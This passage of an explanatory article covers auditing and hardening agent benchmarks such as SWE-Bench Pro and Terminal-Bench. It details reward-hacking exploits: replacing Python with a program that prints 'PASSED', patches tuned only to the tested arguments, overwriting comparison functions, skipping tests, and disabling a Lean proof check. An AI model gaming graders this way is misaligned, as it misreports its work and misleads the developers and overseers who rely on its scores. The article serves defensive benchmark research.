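The third check needs a correct solution that differs from the reference, perhaps from another developer's agent or from a person who hasn't seen the original fix. Without one, a grader that rejects correct answers can go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

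For the fourth check, developers can introduce errors into a correct solution, as Rajan did with scientific outputs, or write a patch that cheats. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that changed no source code but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The script got full marks on SWE-Bench Pro because the original grader ran the tests in the agent's own environment.

Transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In some METR tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalized models that followed the instruction and favoured those that ignored it. On SWE-Bench Pro, 44 runs by two models failed because the agents had correctly updated a data file that the hidden test patch also edited. The patch then no longer applied, so the grader never ran the tests.

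### Tasks that no agent ever solves

When a strong agent fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises checking the task first. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and impossible to solve, and another 10% are so hard that the agent solves them 5% of the time. The agent has a 0.6% chance of failing a given hard task in all of 100 attempts, so about 97% of the tasks it never solves would be broken. After eight attempts, only 23% of the unsolved tasks would be broken.

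Some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable after repair. Dan and colleagues followed 27 repaired instructions in SWE-Bench Pro, and their earlier agents had all failed 18 of those tasks. After the repairs, every frontier system solved 15. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac and use the folder's name if an application's name was unreadable. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the researchers added an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems they tried solved the task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had three tasks that no agent solved in Buchanan and colleagues' runs. After the repairs, some agents solved each of them, though one task still had a pass rate of only 6.7%.

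This reasoning only works with an agent that can solve similar tasks. No model fully solved any of ProgramBench's 200 tasks in May 2026, but that doesn't mean they were all faulty. Discarding every unsolved task would also be a mistake, because it would remove the hardest valid ones.

### The Qwen team's judge of task quality

Large training sets have too many tasks for people to review. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agentic judge that the Qwen team built to review them instead. The judge gets the instruction, the test scripts, a working copy of the repository and sometimes the reference solution, and it can read files and run commands. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The faults it looks for include instructions of only a few words, instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion, and tests of something unrelated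 to the task.

The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of tasks the judge approved that people also approved, and recall is the share of good tasks that the judge approved. Each setup uses the majority of several votes.

| Setup | Clear instruction: precision | Recall | Tests match: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
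| Five votes | 97.2% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| Three votes, with examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Three votes, with examples and reference solution | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The judge is much better at recognising a clear instruction than at deciding whether the tests match it, which requires working out what the tests cover. Even when the judge had the most information, about a quarter of the test sets it approved did not match their instructions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 77 clear instructions and 47 matching test sets, so a few tasks could explain most of the differences between setups.

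Even so, the model trained on the tasks this judge approved did better on two of three benchmarks and about as well on the third. Such a judge is accurate enough for building a training set, where plenty of other tasks can replace the good ones it rejects, but not for building a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

### Rajan's attempts to repair tests

When a developer finds that a wrong patch passes, the obvious repair is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, eight of which accepted wrong patches. In the main version of the experiment, a program first ran each new test on the reference solution and discarded any test that the solution failed. A model judge then voted three times on whether each remaining test would reject the wrong patch.

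Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed, so they would have rejected the project's own fix. One test checked that Django's escape function decoded HTML characters, although its purpose is to encode them. Another gave the same argument twice in one function call, which Python doesn't allow.

Rajan checked the judge by running each test it had endorsed on both the reference solution and the wrong patch. In three runs that had first discarded failing tests, this check settled 42 of the judge's verdicts, and 16 were wrong. Those 16 tests passed on both patches, so they did not reject the wrong one.

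In a separate run without the first filter, the judge marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but only one was. With the filter, it marked five as repaired, and two were. This second result is hard to interpret because a bug in Rajan's pipeline made the tests target a newer set of wrong patches, nearly all of which differed from the ones Rajan had verified. Another script had silently dropped any parts of a patch that didn't apply and then run the tests. Rajan now treats an incomplete patch as an error.

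A grader should run a test whenever the result can settle the question. The Qwen team learned something similar from an agent that grades whole programs. The agent often relied on reading the code and approved plausible programs that didn't work. It also sometimes fixed a program's bugs before grading it.

Models can still write useful tests if a program checks them. Rajan later required every new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. This produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith training data, and for all nine found in Open-SWE-Traces. A test that meets both conditions may still be unfair, because it might reject a different correct solution. Models, not people, had judged the 324 patches wrong.

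### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Buchanan and colleagues used agents to find faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but people decided what to repair, and the agents couldn't change the benchmark. One agent collected each task's files, old transcripts and public bug reports. A second named the likely fault and drafted a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The agents flagged 71.4% of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were among the 28. The agents' findings had influenced the choice of repairs, so the agents might do worse on a fresh benchmark.

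In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction didn't mention. Five such tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. One of the five asks the agent to write a file that works as both C and Python, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed only the tests.

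Some repairs lowered scores. A typesetting task had accepted wrong output because a faulty build left the grader with nothing to compare it with. Its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Across 19 agents, scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues changed SWE-Bench Pro much more extensively, repairing 391 of its 731 tasks and discarding 89. In the last round of audits, one agent compared instructions with tests without running anything and flagged 161 tasks. Then four agents attempted every task, and a judge decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 39 more tasks. Some faults apparently become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

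Twenty-three engineers reviewed the 200 flagged tasks and left 43 unchanged. To check a revised instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution implemented it. The revision went into the benchmark only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is a strong version of the third check, although one extra solution can't cover every valid approach. In the final set of 642 tasks, every reference solution passes, every empty patch fails, and at least one frontier model solves each task. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks.

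The two projects differ on what to change when an instruction and a test conflict. The Terminal-Bench maintainers more often loosened the test, because adding what the test requires to the instruction can give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues kept the tests and corrected the instructions, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental choices in the original developer's code. Correcting the instruction makes sense for a detail that a user would normally specify, such as a file name. If the detail is an accident of the original code, loosening the test is fairer and avoids discarding the task.

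Both benchmarks still accept some wrong work. Rajan's attacker hacked 23 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks. In one, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two used in the tests. The audit of failed runs couldn't have revealed such a gap, because these patches pass. When Dan and colleagues noticed that tests checked too little, they discarded 33 tasks and added an assertion to one, but wrote no new tests.

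Rajan also reconstructed 142 passing rollouts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, mostly on tasks whose tests looked thin, and judged four wrong. Version 2.1 fixes none of the four. One task asks for a program that draws random samples from a given distribution, but the tests use only the standard normal distribution, so a program that fails on skewed distributions can pass. The maintainers had revised this task's instruction and reference solution but not its tests.

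### Loops of attack and repair

Engineers spent 404 hours on the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. At that rate, the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe would take about 446,000 hours. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with three roles. A "hacker" model tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the grader to block the exploit, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that it can still be passed. The loop repeats with the changed grader until the hacker finds no new exploits or the budget runs out.

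The first version used Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Afterward, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the pass rate of its honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

The results on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, were more extreme. To save time, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of the solver. No attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded against the final grader, but none of its honest solutions passed. The fixes had blocked a standard method of loading custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate but the reference solution doesn't use. When the researchers showed the fixer some rejected honest solutions, it relaxed the grader. The pass rate for honest solutions returned to 98%, and attacks still failed.

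Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the loop in two main ways. They moved grading to a separate environment that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They also had a model review each fix, and required that known correct solutions still pass and that a solver complete the task afresh. GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attempted 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

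| Grader | Successful attacks | Successful attacks after reading the grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Loop without checks on fixes | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Repeating the cycle of attack and repair matters because each repair can leave another exploit open. In a task from the Astropy library, the hacker disabled the function that compares results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. After the fixer moved the comparison into the test itself, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early, and the fixer made a repair after each attack. Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to exploit the final version. When the fixer instead saw a batch of attacks and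 made one repair, all three attempts succeeded.

### Whether stricter tests reject more correct work

The last row of the table shows that this danger is real. Without checks on the fixes, the pass rate for honest attempts was 20 points lower than with the full loop, and only a few more attacks were blocked. With the checks, the pass rate was about 2 points lower than with the original tests. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because the honest pass rate counts any attempt that earns the reward, and the original tests could have accepted some honest attempts that were wrong.

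Honest pass rates fell more on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks, where the full loop lowered Claude Opus 5's rate from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 84.5%. Replaying old solutions isn't enough to prevent such losses. In one Terminal-Bench task, a proposed fix accepted all 11 saved solutions but rejected a new one because the grader no longer received a file it needed. The fixer then corrected the mistake. Developers who tighten tests should therefore keep collecting correct solutions, preferably from several models, and measure how many still pass.

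### Whether a fixed grader can stay sound

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward remains effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders. Rajan's results support this, since the stronger attacker got past the same tests far more often. Agents can also cheat graders that use formal methods. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.1 asks for a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs. Rajan's attacker got a false proof accepted by switching off a central part of the check.

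The loops can produce graders that withstand a stronger model than the one that repaired them. Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA. After weaker models repaired the graders, 201 of these tasks (68.1%) resisted three new attempts. Access to the grader's code helped compensate for the weaker hacker's lower ability. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access, Opus 5's rate of successful exploits on Terminal-Bench rose from 12.1% to 25.8%.

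This evidence covers models available at the same time, and Opus 5 had only a few attempts per task, far fewer than an agent gets in a long training run. Opus 5 still succeeded 63.1% of the time when it could read the repaired grader's code, so many gaps remained. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested their loop during training.

The Qwen team's claim is most convincing for exploits, because they depend on what the agent can discover. By contrast, adding a missing file name to the instruction fixes that problem for even the most capable later agents. Maintainers can therefore rerun reference solutions on a schedule to catch changed dependencies, and save the resource-intensive search for exploits for when a stronger model appears or a training run produces a suspicious jump in reward.
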